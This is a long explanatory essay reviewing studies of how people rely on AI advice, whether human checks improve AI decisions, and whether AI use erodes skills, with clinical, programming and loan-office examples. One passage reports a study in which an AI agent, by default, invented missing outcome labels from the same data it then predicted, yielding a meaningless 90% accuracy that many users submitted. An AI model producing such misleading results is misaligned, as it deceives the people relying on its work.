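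The evidence is weaker than that because nobody planted errors in the chatbot's reports to test whether doctors would catch them. And if the chatbot usually suggested what the doctors would have written anyway, their notes would look the same whether they copied or not. Where Tao and colleagues could compare a doctor's notes with the report, the two agreed more than nine times in ten. The specialists spent an average of 15 seconds on each report and about three minutes with each patient. About two-thirds of them found the chatbot useful for their decisions, and most of those particularly valued its suggested diagnoses. Still, the trial makes it unlikely that the reports caused large, systematic changes in what doctors wrote.

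People also ignore good advice, even in experiments famous for showing over-reliance. In Shaw and Nave's first study, people got 29% of the puzzles wrong when the chatbot had the right answer. Wrong advice added about 14 wrong answers per 100 puzzles. If failing to ask counts as under-reliance, people made more errors by using the chatbot too little than by believing it too much. That count is generous, since nobody could have known in advance which answers were right. Under-reliance in the strict sense, rejecting correct advice, was rare, at 7% of the cases in which people asked.

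If the chatbot had been right 90% of the time and people had used it the same way, they would have scored about 67%, while anyone who always followed it would have scored 90%. Doctors may be missing similar gains. Sánchez reviews a trial of 50 doctors in which those with access to GPT-4 scored 76% on difficult written cases, while GPT-4 alone scored 92%. Over-reliance and under-reliance can occur in the same office, and telling everyone to be more sceptical will reduce the first but increase the second.

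### What makes people check more

In the third of Shaw and Nave's experiments, paying people for correct answers and giving them immediate feedback raised the share of wrong advice they rejected from 20% to 42%. They also followed correct advice slightly more often, so they had become better at telling correct advice from wrong, not just more suspicious. They still accepted wrong advice more than half the time.

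Since these people got both money and feedback, the experiment can't show which mattered, but the other two sets of experiments give some idea. Marcoccia and colleagues offered money without feedback. People gained 10 cents for a correct answer, lost 10 cents for a wrong one and got nothing for declining. They asked for advice a little less often, and their accuracy rose from 10% to 17%, from 11% to 16% and from 7% to 14% in the three experiments. But people without AI got around 30% right, and even with money at stake they declined to answer several times as often as people with AI. Under this payment rule, people with AI in Study 3 would have lost about 36 cents on average over the six questions, and people without it about three cents.

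Jones and colleagues gave feedback without money, and it cut the share of people who gave in to a consistently wrong model from 48% to 21%. The tasks were too different for a strict comparison, but feedback seems to work better than money. It is also harder to provide. A loan officer, for example, may wait years to learn that a borrower has defaulted. Her bank could shorten the wait by mixing old files into her work and telling her afterwards how those loans turned out. But this would cover only loans the bank had made, and if the software is usually right, the feedback would also teach her to defer to it.

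Another approach is to have people form their own view before they see the AI's, as in set-up (b). *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) tested three designs for making people think before they accepted advice, using 199 participants. The designs made people decide before seeing the advice, wait for it, or ask for it. They reduced over-reliance compared with showing people the advice and an explanation. But people gave the worst ratings to the designs that reduced it most, so a company that chooses software by how much its staff like it may well reject them. The designs also did more for people who enjoy effortful thinking, and Shaw and Nave found that such people were already less affected by wrong advice.

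In Dolan (2026), *High trust in AI leaves individuals vulnerable to “cognitive surrender,” study finds*, Shaw similarly recommends that people who want to protect their skills or critical thinking work out their own answer first, then use AI to challenge or refine it. This probably helps, but it isn't enough. Everyone in Jones and colleagues' experiments answered every question and stated their confidence before receiving any advice, and many still gave up correct answers. A first opinion gives the loan officer something to compare with the recommendation, but she still has to decide which to believe.

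An explanation of why the software recommends refusal lets the officer look for flaws in its reasoning, but it can also make a wrong answer more convincing. In Jones and colleagues' third experiment, some people saw only a one-line message with the model's answer, while others could discuss the question with the model. The model's answer to the last question was always wrong. Of the people who saw only the message, 17% accepted the wrong answer, compared with 42% of those who had a conversation.

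Another problem, according to Sánchez, is that many explanations of AI output come from a separate calculation made after the prediction. They only approximate what the system did, and different methods can give contradictory explanations of the same prediction. A radiologist who reads such an explanation may trust the system more without becoming better at spotting its errors. Sánchez prefers models simple enough for people to follow directly, along with explicit statements of uncertainty and links to identified sources.

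Sánchez also suggests, as an untested hypothesis, that AI helps most when its output is easy to check. When software marks a spot on a mammogram, the radiologist knows where to look. A fluent paragraph arguing for a diagnosis is much harder to check, because the doctor has to redo most of the diagnostic work. Similarly, a loan officer can verify "refuse: the payslips on pages 3 and 7 show different employers" in a few seconds, but checking three well-written sentences about the applicant's unstable finances could take longer than the officer has for the whole file.

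## Whether a human check improves the result

A loan officer who catches some of her software's errors can still make its decisions worse overall, because she will also overrule some of its correct decisions. Suppose again that she judges 80% of files correctly alone and the software 88%. In a day of 200 files, the software gets 176 right and 24 wrong. She overrules it 20 times, correcting eight errors and spoiling 12 correct answers. Together they get 172 files right, or 86%, which is better than she would do alone but worse than the software would.

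A person and an AI show complementarity when they do better together than either does alone. Researchers call it augmentation when the pair does better than the person alone, and the officer and her software meet only this easier standard. A bank deciding whether to buy software for its officers should compare the pair with the officers alone. A bank that already has the software and is deciding whether officers should keep reviewing its output should compare the pair with the software alone.

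Let a be the AI's accuracy, c the share of its errors that the person corrects, and s the share of its correct answers that she spoils. Together they score a + (1 − a)·c − a·s, so her check helps only if

c / s > a / (1 − a).

To improve on software that is right 88% of the time, an officer has to be more than 7.3 times as likely to overrule a wrong answer as a right one. The officer in the example is only about five times as likely, because she corrects a third of the errors and spoils about 7% of the correct answers. If an update raised the software's accuracy to 97%, she would have to be more than 32 times as likely. If she kept overruling at the same rates, she would correct two errors a day and spoil 13 correct answers, which would lower the accuracy from 97% to 91.5%. An officer who signs everything leaves the software's accuracy unchanged.

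### What 106 experiments found

*When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each experiment measured the performance of people alone, AI alone and the two together. The paper expressed 370 comparisons as Hedges' g, the difference between two average scores divided by the typical spread of scores. By convention, 0.2 is a small difference and 0.5 a medium one.

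| Comparison | Average g |
|---|---|
| Pair against the person alone | +0.64 |
| Pair against the better of the two | −0.23 |
| The same, for tasks that involve deciding | −0.27 |
| The same, for tasks that involve creating | +0.19 |
| The same, where the AI was better alone | −0.54 |
| The same, where the person was better alone | +0.46 |

On average, then, people did better with AI than alone, but adding a person did not improve on the AI's own results. Deciding meant choosing from a fixed set of options, as the loan officer does, and creating meant producing something open-ended, such as text or an image. Only 34 comparisons involved creating, too few to rule out an average gain of zero, but the difference between the two kinds of task was statistically significant. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people and AI divide creative work more naturally, because a person can supply the idea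 and leave the routine parts to the AI. In most of the decision experiments, the person and the AI each made the whole decision, and the person then chose between their answers.

The person's own skill mattered a great deal. In one set of experiments, people used an AI that was 73% accurate both at spotting fake hotel reviews and at identifying birds. People alone scored 55% on the reviews, and the pair scored 69%, below the AI. On the birds, people alone scored 81% and the pair scored 90%. Vaccaro and colleagues hypothesise that people who are good at a task are also good at telling when to distrust the AI. If so, human checks will tend to stop improving accuracy once AI is better at the task than the people checking it.

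The results varied greatly between experiments, most of which predate today's chatbots. In small studies, comparing the human-AI pair with whichever partner scored higher alone also makes the pair look slightly worse than it is, because the higher score is partly luck.

Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026), in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, object that the experiments gave people little chance to learn. They re-examined the same studies and found that a typical one was a single session of about 30 decisions with no practice. Only ten of the 74 papers included feedback on whether people had been right. When people got this feedback along with explanations of the AI's advice, the person and AI together tended to outperform whichever of them did better alone (g = +0.30, though the true average could be zero). When people got explanations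 without feedback, the pair did clearly worse (−0.31). No experiment varied the feedback itself, so other differences between the studies could account for the gap.

### Trials of doctors, AI and both

*Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2024) reports the trial of 50 American doctors that Sánchez reviews. The researchers included Parsons and Rodman, who argue that a doctor must remain accountable. The doctors had an hour to work through up to six difficult written cases. Those with GPT-4 barely outscored those with only their usual reference sources, while GPT-4 alone scored 16 points above the doctors without it. When GPT-4 worked alone, it had instructions carefully written by the researchers, whereas the doctors wrote their own. "Alone" is slightly misleading, because clinicians had already examined each patient and picked out the relevant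 facts. Goh and colleagues warn that the result does not justify diagnosis without a doctor's oversight.

Later trials found that AI helped doctors more:

- Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2025), in *From Tool to Teammate*, tested 70 doctors in the same format. They used a version of GPT-4 with instructions to compare its own diagnosis with the doctor's and comment on the differences.
- Bentegeac, Le Guellec and colleagues (2026), in *Randomized Controlled Trial of Large Language Model–Assisted Diagnostic Accuracy in Nephrology*, gave 97 clinicians, mostly kidney specialists, up to ten hard kidney cases. About half of them saw GPT-5's suggestions after answering and could then revise.
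- Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro (2026), in *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations*, had 13 Spanish family doctors hold 260 spoken consultations with simulated patients. In about half of these, software listened in and displayed possible diagnoses.

| Trial | Doctors alone | Doctors with AI | AI alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goh and colleagues | 74% | 76% | 92% |
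| Everett and colleagues | 75% | 82% to 85% | 87% or 90% (the paper gives both) |
| Bentegeac and colleagues | 37.2% | 57.5% | 77.1% |
| Cusacovich and colleagues | 62.3% | 74.6% | No clear difference from the doctors |

The first two trials scored the quality of the doctors' reasoning, and the other two counted a case as right if any of up to three answers was the correct diagnosis. Doctors with AI did not clearly beat the AI alone in any of the four. *Large Language Model Influence on Management Reasoning*, a trial of 92 doctors, tested treatment decisions. According to *AI Consilium* (2026), the doctors with GPT-4 in that trial scored higher than those without it but took longer, and they did not reliably outperform GPT-4 alone.

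Over-reliance can't explain the shortfall in the kidney trial. GPT-5 had the right answer in 178 instances where a clinician had first answered wrongly, but the clinicians corrected their answers in only 85. Of the 69 answers that were right at first, one became wrong after a bad suggestion. The 69 seem to include answers that GPT-5 agreed with, so this rate overstates how well the clinicians resisted bad advice. They still lost only one correct answer by accepting bad advice, compared with the 93 they missed by rejecting good advice.

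People who have already committed to an answer may be slow to give it up. Everett and colleagues tested this by having some doctors consult the AI before answering and others answer before consulting it. Overall, the AI-first group scored 85% and the answer-first group 82%, a difference that could be due to chance. On the final diagnosis and next steps, however, the AI-first group did 8.9% better. Forming a view first, as the loan officer does in set-up (b), gives people some protection against bad advice, but it may also make them cling to their own mistakes.

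Unlike most studies of wrong advice, the Spanish trial used software that produced suggestions in every consultation but showed them only in some. When the software's main suggestion was wrong, doctors who could see it gave the same wrong diagnosis 57% of the time, and doctors who could not see it did so 40% of the time. Most of the apparent copying may therefore have been errors the doctors would have made by themselves, and the remaining 17-point difference could be due to chance.

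AI also seemed to help greatly on the hardest quarter of the cases and to do slight harm on the easiest. But Cusacovich and colleagues defined a case's difficulty by how well the unaided doctors had done on it. This exaggerates such a pattern, because cases on which those doctors were merely unlucky count as hard. One of the three researchers works for the company that makes the software.

### How the advice looks

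In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) tested whether the format of AI advice affects how well people check it. They asked 101 American radiologists to diagnose 20 cases from scans and short descriptions. Some worked without AI, and the rest saw GPT-4's output as a diagnosis with little or no explanation, a ranked list of five diagnoses, or a diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning.

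Radiologists who saw the AI's step-by-step reasoning scored 12.2 points higher than those without AI. Those who saw only a diagnosis scored 5 points higher, and those who saw a list of five possible diagnoses scored 2.5 points higher, but either gain could be chance. When the first diagnosis on the list was wrong, radiologists who saw the list gave that diagnosis 63% to 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for those who saw the reasoning. Spitzer and colleagues suggest that a list of five looks complete, so people stop thinking of other possibilities.

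This result is promising for designing better checks, but it isn't conclusive. GPT-4 was more often right when it set out its reasoning, so the radiologists who saw it also had better advice, and the 30% figure comes from only four cases. In cases where GPT-4 did equally well in every format, the reasoning no longer made a significant difference. GPT-4 alone outperformed all the groups.

### Sending people the uncertain cases

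People who can't improve on an AI in general might still help with the cases that are hard for it. Xu, Dahmani and colleagues tested this in *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026), using GPT-5-mini, more than 420 members of the public, and nearly 1,600 questions that ranged from science problems to spotting deception. People's answers could replace the AI's only when its confidence was low.

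GPT-5-mini got 68.9% of the test questions right, and a majority vote of the people got 49.9%. The best way of dividing the questions between them scored 69.3%, a gain of 0.4 points that could easily be due to luck. People were right and the AI wrong on only 8.9% of questions, so even a perfect division would have reached only about 78%. The AI's confidence was also a poor guide to which questions those were, and on the deception questions it separated right answers from wrong ones no better than chance.

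Xu and colleagues then took 122 of the questions on which the AI was least confident and showed people its two likeliest answers, each with a short explanation. People's accuracy rose from 28.4% to 38.3%, about level with the AI's 37.7%. They gained 17.4 points on questions the AI had right, but only 5.3 points, which could be chance, on questions it had wrong. Xu and colleagues interpret this as over-reliance. On tedious questions, people used a wrong suggestion as a shortcut, and they favoured the first suggestion even when the second was correct. Still, people did not become less accurate overall on the questions the AI had wrong. None of the participants were experts, who might have caught more of the AI's errors.

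### When a check adds value

A human check can improve the result a lot if the person's errors are unrelated to the AI's. In *Human–AI collectives most accurately diagnose clinical vignettes* (Zöller, Berger and colleagues, 2025), five language models, including GPT-4, diagnosed 2,133 written cases that doctors had already diagnosed separately. A formula then merged the lists of diagnoses, giving more weight to higher-ranked diagnoses and to more accurate sources. Adding one doctor's list to a model's list improved accuracy, even though four of the five models were more accurate than the average doctor. When a model's list left out the correct diagnosis, an individual doctor had listed it about a third of the time.

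In the loan office, suppose the officer is wrong on 20% of files and the software on 12%, and their errors are unrelated. Both are wrong on 2.4% of files. They disagree on 27%, and the software is right in about two-thirds of those cases. The bank gets 80% of files right if it always follows the officer and 88% if it always follows the software. To do better, it needs more information about the disputed files, which it could get by sending them to a second officer who has seen neither answer. If that officer is also right 80% of the time, with unrelated errors, the bank gets 92% of files right, with about 54 extra reviews a day. The real gain would be smaller, because a file that is hard for one officer is usually hard for the other, and often for the software. Whether the gain justified the extra salary would depend on what each error costs.

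The arrangement works only if each opinion is formed independently, and an AI can fail to do that as easily as a person can. Everett and colleagues told their model to analyse each case before considering the doctor's answer, but the doctor had pasted in both together. The transcripts suggest that the answer influenced the model anyway.

A check also adds value when the person knows something the AI doesn't, or can recognise work that makes no sense. In *Impact of Expertise and Trust on AI-assisted Work*, Ma, Koedinger and colleagues (2026) gave 20 professionals an AI agent and 30 minutes to build a model that predicts which employees will leave a company. The data did not record who had left. By default, the agent made up this information from the same figures it then used to make the predictions, which produced a meaningless accuracy of 90% or more. Eleven of the 20 handed in work with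 this flaw, even though the instructions pointed out the gap in the data. People with more expertise in data science questioned the agent's assumptions more often but finished less of the task. This seriously limits expert checks when agents can produce work much faster than experts can question it.

People and AI can also work together by deciding in advance who does which part of a task. Few researchers have tried this. Only three of the experiments that Vaccaro and colleagues pooled did so, and their average gain could be due to chance. Xu and colleagues had GPT-5-mini split questions into parts and gave people the parts on which its confidence was low. This helped with questions about long texts. It did not help with detecting deception, because dividing up a task can remove the question on which a person would have been useful. For example, the AI split a suspicious conversation about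 gardening into questions about gardening, so nobody considered whether one of the speakers was lying.

### Trials with real patients

Breast screening offers the best evidence that results can improve with less human checking. Sánchez reviews a Swedish trial that randomly assigned nearly 106,000 women to standard screening, in which two radiologists read each scan, or to screening with AI support. AI support raised the number of cancers found from 5.0 to 6.4 per 1,000 women, while the radiologists' reading workload fell by 44%. Cancers diagnosed between screenings, some of which radiologists may have missed, were no more common with AI support. The trial did not test AI alone, so it can't show whether the remaining human readings improved on the software. Some screening already happens without human readings. Sánchez also describes a system for diabetic eye disease that met its regulatory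 targets in a trial of 900 people with no specialist reviewing its results.

A trial in Kenya reversed the roles, with AI checking clinicians' work. Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (2026), in *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, randomly assigned 103 clinical officers, who treat patients after a three-year diploma, to work with or without a language model that reviewed their notes and raised alerts. Across 9,691 patients, treatment failed within 14 days for 2.2% of those whose officer had the AI and 2.0% of the others. After adjustment for differences between clinics and officers, the results slightly favoured the AI, but the difference could be due to chance. Expert reviewers did rate the diagnoses and treatment plans of officers with AI as better. Because treatment rarely failed in either group, the trial could easily have missed a modest benefit to patients.

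The officers, like the kidney specialists, often turned down good advice. Experts reviewed 1,000 of the most serious alerts and judged the AI's advice sound in 92% of them, but the officers followed it fully in only 19.5%. The experts considered the officers' responses unjustified in 72% of cases, although the experts weren't present and may have missed some good reasons.

When a clinician and an AI work well together, each supplies what the other lacks. WNYC's *This AI tool promises a 'second pair of eyes' to clinicians* describes an officer who heard an abnormal sound in an infant's heart. She credits the AI with helping her find a defect that she says she would otherwise have missed. The AI worked only from her notes, so someone still had to listen to the infant's heart.

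All of these trials used older models than those now available. If the newer models are more accurate, people who reject their advice as often as the officers and kidney specialists did will lose more by doing so.

### What accuracy scores leave out

The bank in the first example gets four more files wrong each day because it keeps its officer, but it may have good reasons to keep her. Vaccaro and colleagues accept that legal, ethical or safety considerations can rule out full automation. In that case, the human-AI pair should be compared with the person alone, and the pair usually does better.

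Consent is one such consideration, because a treatment plan gets the same accuracy score whether or not the patient understood and agreed to it. Appeal is another, since an applicant refused a loan may want to put her case to someone who can change the decision, even if the refusal was correct. Accountability is a third. Sánchez notes that an identifiable doctor is responsible for an unaided decision, while responsibility for an AI-supported one is spread across developers, hospitals and users.

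*Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare*, a review of 140 studies, found that researchers often discuss accountability and patient safety but rarely test them. A hospital that accepts slightly worse diagnoses for the sake of accountability therefore has little evidence of how much accountability it gains.

These considerations also don't require a person to check every decision. Consent requires a conversation before the decision, an appeal requires someone with time and authority after it, and a manager who chose the software could answer for its results. An officer with 2.4 minutes for each file can do little to provide any of these. If her bank let the software decide and had her hear appeals properly, as in set-up (d), it might get more files right and also give refused applicants a real hearing. It would still need to check a sample of approved loans, because approved applicants don't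 appeal.

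## Whether relying on AI weakens the ability to judge

A person who reviews AI output can catch only the errors she can recognise. A check that is worth $12 when she catches 60% of errors would be worth only $8 if relying on AI cut her detection rate to 40%. A bank that pays $10 for each check would then save money by dropping it, and she would get even less practice, as Bainbridge's plant operators did. Checkers also need to be better as the software improves, because there are fewer errors for them to correct and more right answers that they might wrongly change.

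Her detection rate could fall for several reasons. An officer with ten years' experience might forget how to spot a forged payslip. A recruit who joined after the software arrived might never learn. Or either might have the skill but not look closely, because the software usually does the checking. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* (Liu, Han and colleagues, 2026), a review of medical education, uses "deskilling" only for losses like the experienced officer's and calls problems like the recruit's "never-skilling".

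Practice might restore a forgotten skill, but a recruit who never learned it needs teaching from scratch, and an officer who has stopped looking may need only a reason to look. To tell these cases apart, researchers have to test people without AI when those people have good reason to try.

### Colonoscopy with the AI switched off

In a colonoscopy, a doctor examines the bowel with a camera and looks for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. The standard measure of her performance is the adenoma detection rate, the share of patients in whom she finds at least one. AI software can help by marking suspicious spots on the screen.

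*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) covers 19 doctors at four Polish centres that introduced such software in late 2021. From then on it was active only on some days, so the researchers could see how the doctors did without it. They compared 795 colonoscopies from the three months before the software arrived with 648 unaided ones from the three months after. The detection rate fell from 28.4% to 22.4%. Allowing for chance, the true drop could be anywhere from 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points. The doctors had nearly 28 years' experience on average.

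A comparison of one period with another can't show that AI caused the drop. Poland suspended its screening programme on 1 January 2022, in the middle of the study. This freed the centres to take more patients from their waiting lists, and the number of colonoscopies in the study rose from 795 in the first period to 1,382 in the second, including those done with AI. The later patients may have had fewer adenomas, or the doctors may have hurried. Budzyń and colleagues adjusted for the patients' age and sex, and the drop remained, but they had no record of how long each examination took. Rates also fell the most at the two centres where they had been highest, as would happen if those early rates were partly luck.

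The results with AI add to the doubt. Doctors using the software found adenomas in 25.3% of patients, which is also below the earlier unaided rate, although the difference could be due to chance. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that doctors had become worse at working unaided, and that randomised trials may therefore exaggerate the benefit of AI by comparing it with doctors whose skills it has already weakened. But the same figures would appear if the later patients had fewer adenomas.

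Even if AI did cause the drop, the doctors may not have lost any skill. Each had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies. The analysis includes 734 colonoscopies with AI, or about 39 per doctor, though the doctors also did some that it leaves out. It seems more likely that they got used to waiting for the AI's marks than that a few dozen colonoscopies with it erased what they knew. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that the doctors became less motivated and less focused. The doctors also found as many advanced adenomas per colonoscopy as before, so they may mostly have missed less dangerous growths, but advanced ones were too rare to be sure.

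The main evidence on the other side comes from Okumura and colleagues (2025), in *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection*. They followed one centre for three years, with AI in half of its examination rooms, and analysed 4,712 colonoscopies after matching similar patients. In the rooms without AI, doctors who had started with a detection rate of at least 25% continued to improve, and the others showed no significant change. Three years is a much better test of lasting loss than three months, but this study wasn't randomised either, covered only one centre and left out examinations by novices. It also had no group of doctors who never used AI, so it can't rule out that the doctors would have improved more without it.

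Little of the clinical evidence bears directly on lost skill. Sánchez examined nine main studies of AI and clinical reasoning in detail, and only the Polish one measured how doctors perform without AI after using it. He classes the Polish study as a "signal", meaning that it can suggest a hypothesis but not establish one. His review does not discuss Okumura and colleagues' study. The experiments in which doctors followed wrong advice show only what happens while the AI is present, and a radiologist who accepts a bad suggestion may still read the next scan well alone.

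### Programmers who learn with AI

The evidence that AI can prevent people from learning is stronger, because it comes from randomised experiments. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (Shen and Tamkin, 2026), 52 programmers had up to 35 minutes for two tasks with Trio, a library of ready-made code that none of them had used before. All could search the web, and half also had an AI assistant that could write the full solution. Everyone then took a quiz on Trio without AI. Tamkin works at Anthropic, which sells AI for programming, and Shen did the work as part of an Anthropic research programme, so the company had no obvious interest in a result that made AI look bad.

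The programmers with AI scored 4.15 points lower on the 27-point quiz, or about 15 percentage points, although the paper gives it as 17%. The Decoder reports average scores of around 50% with AI and 65% without, and average times of about 23 and 25 minutes. The difference in time could easily be due to chance. The gap in scores was largest on questions about finding faults in code, the skill a person needs to check an AI's work. Shen and Tamkin think this is because people without AI ran into more errors, typically three compared with one, and had to fix them on their own.

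Shen and Tamkin also watched recordings of the programmers who had AI and sorted 24 of them by how they used it:

| Way of using AI | People | Average quiz score | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had AI write code, then asked questions to understand it | 2 | 86% | 24 min |
| Asked for code and explanations together | 3 | 68% | 24 min |
| Asked only about concepts and wrote the code themselves | 7 | 65% | 22 min |
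| Had AI write everything | 4 | 39% | 19.5 min |
| Started by asking questions, then handed the work over | 4 | 35% | 22 min |
| Had AI find and fix faults repeatedly | 4 | 24% | 31 min |

The 12 people in the top three rows averaged about 69%, roughly level with those who had no AI, while the other 12 averaged about 33%. Asking AI for explanations may not explain the gap, because the programmers chose how to use it, and those who asked about concepts may have been more curious or more able to begin with. The groups are also tiny. To find out whether asking for explanations protects learning, researchers would have to assign people to do it at random.

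The experiment lasted about an hour, and the programmers were paid a flat $150 and told to finish as fast as possible. They had less reason to learn Trio than someone who would need it at work the next day. The experiment also used a chatbot based on GPT-4o, now an old model. Shen and Tamkin expect AI agents to harm learning more, because they leave people with less to do.

In *(Im)Paired Programming*, Balepur, Baumler and colleagues (2026) asked 54 computer science students to build a web-based variant of noughts and crosses on a larger board. Half had an AI agent that edited their code directly. The others had a chatbot that gave only short, generic examples, so they had to write or adapt the code themselves. The students with the agent produced better games in less time, but did much worse on questions about their own code.

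All the students then had to add features to their games without the agent. Those who had used it started from better code but understood it less, so they did about as well as the others. Among students whose first versions were equally good, those who had used the agent did worse. Students who approved the agent's changes one file at a time understood more than those who let them through automatically (78% against 62% on the questions), but less than the average student with the chatbot. Most of them preferred the agent anyway, and one student asked what the point was of "learning all this" if AI can build it.

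Balepur and colleagues point out that understanding one's own code is different from general skill. An excellent programmer may know little about a program she had an agent write. This lack of knowledge still matters for oversight, just as a loan officer who knows the business well can't defend a decision on a file she hasn't read. With the agent, weaker students also handed in code as accurate as stronger students' code, so a manager who looked only at the finished work would not know whom to trust to check it.

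*When the Scaffold Stays On* (Yao, 2026) covers a much longer period. Yao followed 10,419 users of a competitive programming site from 2018 to 2025 and linked them to the entrants of two international contests that ban AI and supervise competitors in person. He argues that AI harms skill when it replaces practice but may speed up learning when it adds to practice, and that qualifying rounds without AI select the people who practised. This fits the split among Shen and Tamkin's programmers. But Yao did not assign how people used AI, so he can't rule out that more determined people both practised more and used AI differently.

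### Office workers who report less effort

The best-known evidence on office work is a 2025 survey by Lee and colleagues. Shen and Tamkin report that the knowledge workers who took part said they put in less mental effort when they used generative AI.

This is weak evidence that the people surveyed have lost any ability. Most tools save effort, and someone who takes the lift every day can usually still climb the stairs. The survey didn't test what people could do without AI, or compare them with how they were before they started using it. Another survey that Shen and Tamkin cite links frequent AI use to weaker critical thinking, but people who find critical thinking hard may turn to AI more often.

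Self-reports have some value. In Balepur and colleagues' study, students who used the agent said they understood their code less, and their ratings matched their test results fairly well. But it is easier to notice that you don't understand a program you have just submitted than that your judgement has declined over three years. People may also fail to notice when things go wrong, as the overconfident puzzle-solvers in Shaw and Nave's study did.

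Experiments on office tasks suggest that using AI often leaves people's own skills unchanged. Shen and Tamkin describe one by Wu and colleagues in which AI helped people write documents such as performance reviews and welcome emails, but the improvement disappeared when they did later tasks alone. Wiles and colleagues saw the same with consultants who used AI for data science, and compared the AI to an exoskeleton. Someone who takes off an exoskeleton is no weaker than before she put it on. The danger is that an employer may mistake the AI's abilities for the worker's own and put her in charge of checking it.

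Some people do say they learn from AI. *To Boldly Go Where No One Has Gone Before* (Choudhuri, 2026) surveyed 331 Microsoft developers about what AI let them do that they couldn't do before. About 37% described work that had been beyond their reach, and some said they had learned new skills. These are self-reports too, so they deserve the same caution as reports of reduced effort.

### Which skills can lapse

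Many people are slower at mental arithmetic than their grandparents were, and few regret it. Van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025), in a letter also titled *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, make a similar argument about the Polish doctors, calling the change "skill reallocation". If software reliably finds polyps, a doctor can focus less on searching each frame and more on exposing the whole bowel and deciding what to do about what she finds. In their view, this becomes unsafe only if hospitals fail to preserve the abilities people need when automation is "absent, degraded, or misleading".

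A skill can be allowed to lapse if nobody has to catch the machine's errors or do the work without it. Long division is one such skill, because calculators almost never get it wrong and nearly everyone has one to hand. People still need rough estimation, because they still press the wrong keys and someone has to notice when a $3,000 loan has become a $30,000 one.

Van de Sande and colleagues mention calculators and autopilot together, but the two differ because a pilot has to take over when the autopilot fails. Budzyń and colleagues note in their reply that heavy automation has weakened pilots' manual skills.

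Doctors who use AI in colonoscopy still need their own skill, as pilots do with autopilot. Calafiore (2026), in *AI lifts adenoma detection across all skill levels*, reports on a study of more than 334,000 colonoscopies in US veterans' hospitals, in which AI raised detection rates whatever the doctor's skill. But even if the software is always on, it can only mark what the camera shows. In another letter about the Polish study, the gastroenterologists Levartovsky and Kopylov warn that current devices don't alert a doctor who has left part of the bowel wall out of view or pulled the camera out too quickly. A doctor who has learned to wait for the software's marks may therefore miss growths in areas the camera didn't show.

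At the bank, an officer who reviews recommendations, as in set-up (c), has to be able to spot a bad one, and an officer who hears appeals, as in (d), has to be able to assess an applicant whom the software has refused. The bank doesn't need every officer to keep these skills, though. It could have five of its 50 officers decide a sample of files without the software, which would maintain their skill and give the bank independent answers to compare with the software's. Those five will eventually retire, so the bank also has to train successors, which is harder if it has stopped hiring juniors.

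Van de Sande and colleagues recommend that doctors regularly practise without AI, either in routine work or in simulation. In the Polish data, doctors found adenomas in about three fewer patients per 100 on days without AI than on days with it. That difference could be chance, but if it is real, doctors who practise without AI in routine work will miss adenomas they would have found with it. Simulation avoids this harm, provided it is realistic enough to keep doctors in practice.

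### What would settle the question

Budzyń and colleagues call for randomised crossover trials, in which each doctor works for a while with AI and for a while without it, in random order. This design reduces the effect of differences between doctors, but a doctor who loses a skill while using AI may not have recovered it by the time her results without AI are measured. A better long-run study would randomly assign both trainees and experienced staff to work with AI all the time, with AI except on regular practice days, or without it, and follow them for several years.

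Every few months, the researchers would test everyone without AI on cases with known answers. On some tests, they would offer a large reward for accuracy. If the reward restored performance, people had only been making less effort. If it didn't, but a few weeks of practice did, they had lost a skill that they could recover. Trainees who had never reached the standard of those taught without AI would be cases of never-skilling. For oversight, the most important measure would be how many planted errors people caught with the AI switched on, since human checkers are there to catch errors while the AI is in use.

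Such a study would need about 820 colonoscopies in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a drop from 28.4% to 22.4%, and more if doctors differ a lot from one another. For a drop half that size, it would need about 3,400 in each group. Sánchez proposes that hospitals regularly audit how their doctors perform without AI, but chance variation limits what these audits can show about one doctor. A doctor who does 100 unaided colonoscopies in each of two years has about a one in six chance of seeing her rate fall by six points or more even if her skill hasn't changed.

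The study should also include decisions with no correct answer. All the tests so far concern things like adenomas and faulty code, where researchers can count mistakes. Nobody has measured whether doctors who rely on AI become less likely to ask what the 84-year-old woman wants before they prescribe the blood thinner. Researchers could find out by sending actors to play such patients and recording whether the doctor asks.

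## Whether AI use at work is moving from assistance to replacement

If the displacement argument is right, offices will drift from set-up (b), where the loan officer forms her own view first, to set-up (c), where she mostly signs recommendations. Researchers have to judge whether this is happening from indirect signs, such as how people phrase their requests to AI and which jobs employers stop filling. Much of the most detailed data comes from Anthropic, which sells its chatbot Claude to businesses. The company gains if AI looks important at work and if it doesn't seem to hurt workers.

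### What the Economic Index counts

Since February 2025, Anthropic has published the Economic Index, a series of reports on how people use Claude. Software sorts conversations into five types by how the user and Claude share the work, and Anthropic groups these types into automation and augmentation.

| Type | Group | Example from a loan office |
|---|---|---|
| Directive | Automation | "Write a refusal letter for this applicant" |
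| Feedback loop | Automation | The user pastes in error messages until a spreadsheet formula works |
| Task iteration | Augmentation | The user and Claude revise a letter together over several messages |
| Learning | Augmentation | "How do lenders treat income from self-employment?" |
| Validation | Augmentation | "Here is my assessment. Have I missed anything?" |

In the first report, 57% of conversations on Claude.ai, the website for individual users, were classed as augmentation. The share fell to 47% in August 2025, then rose to 52% in November and 53% in February 2026, so it has not moved steadily in either direction.

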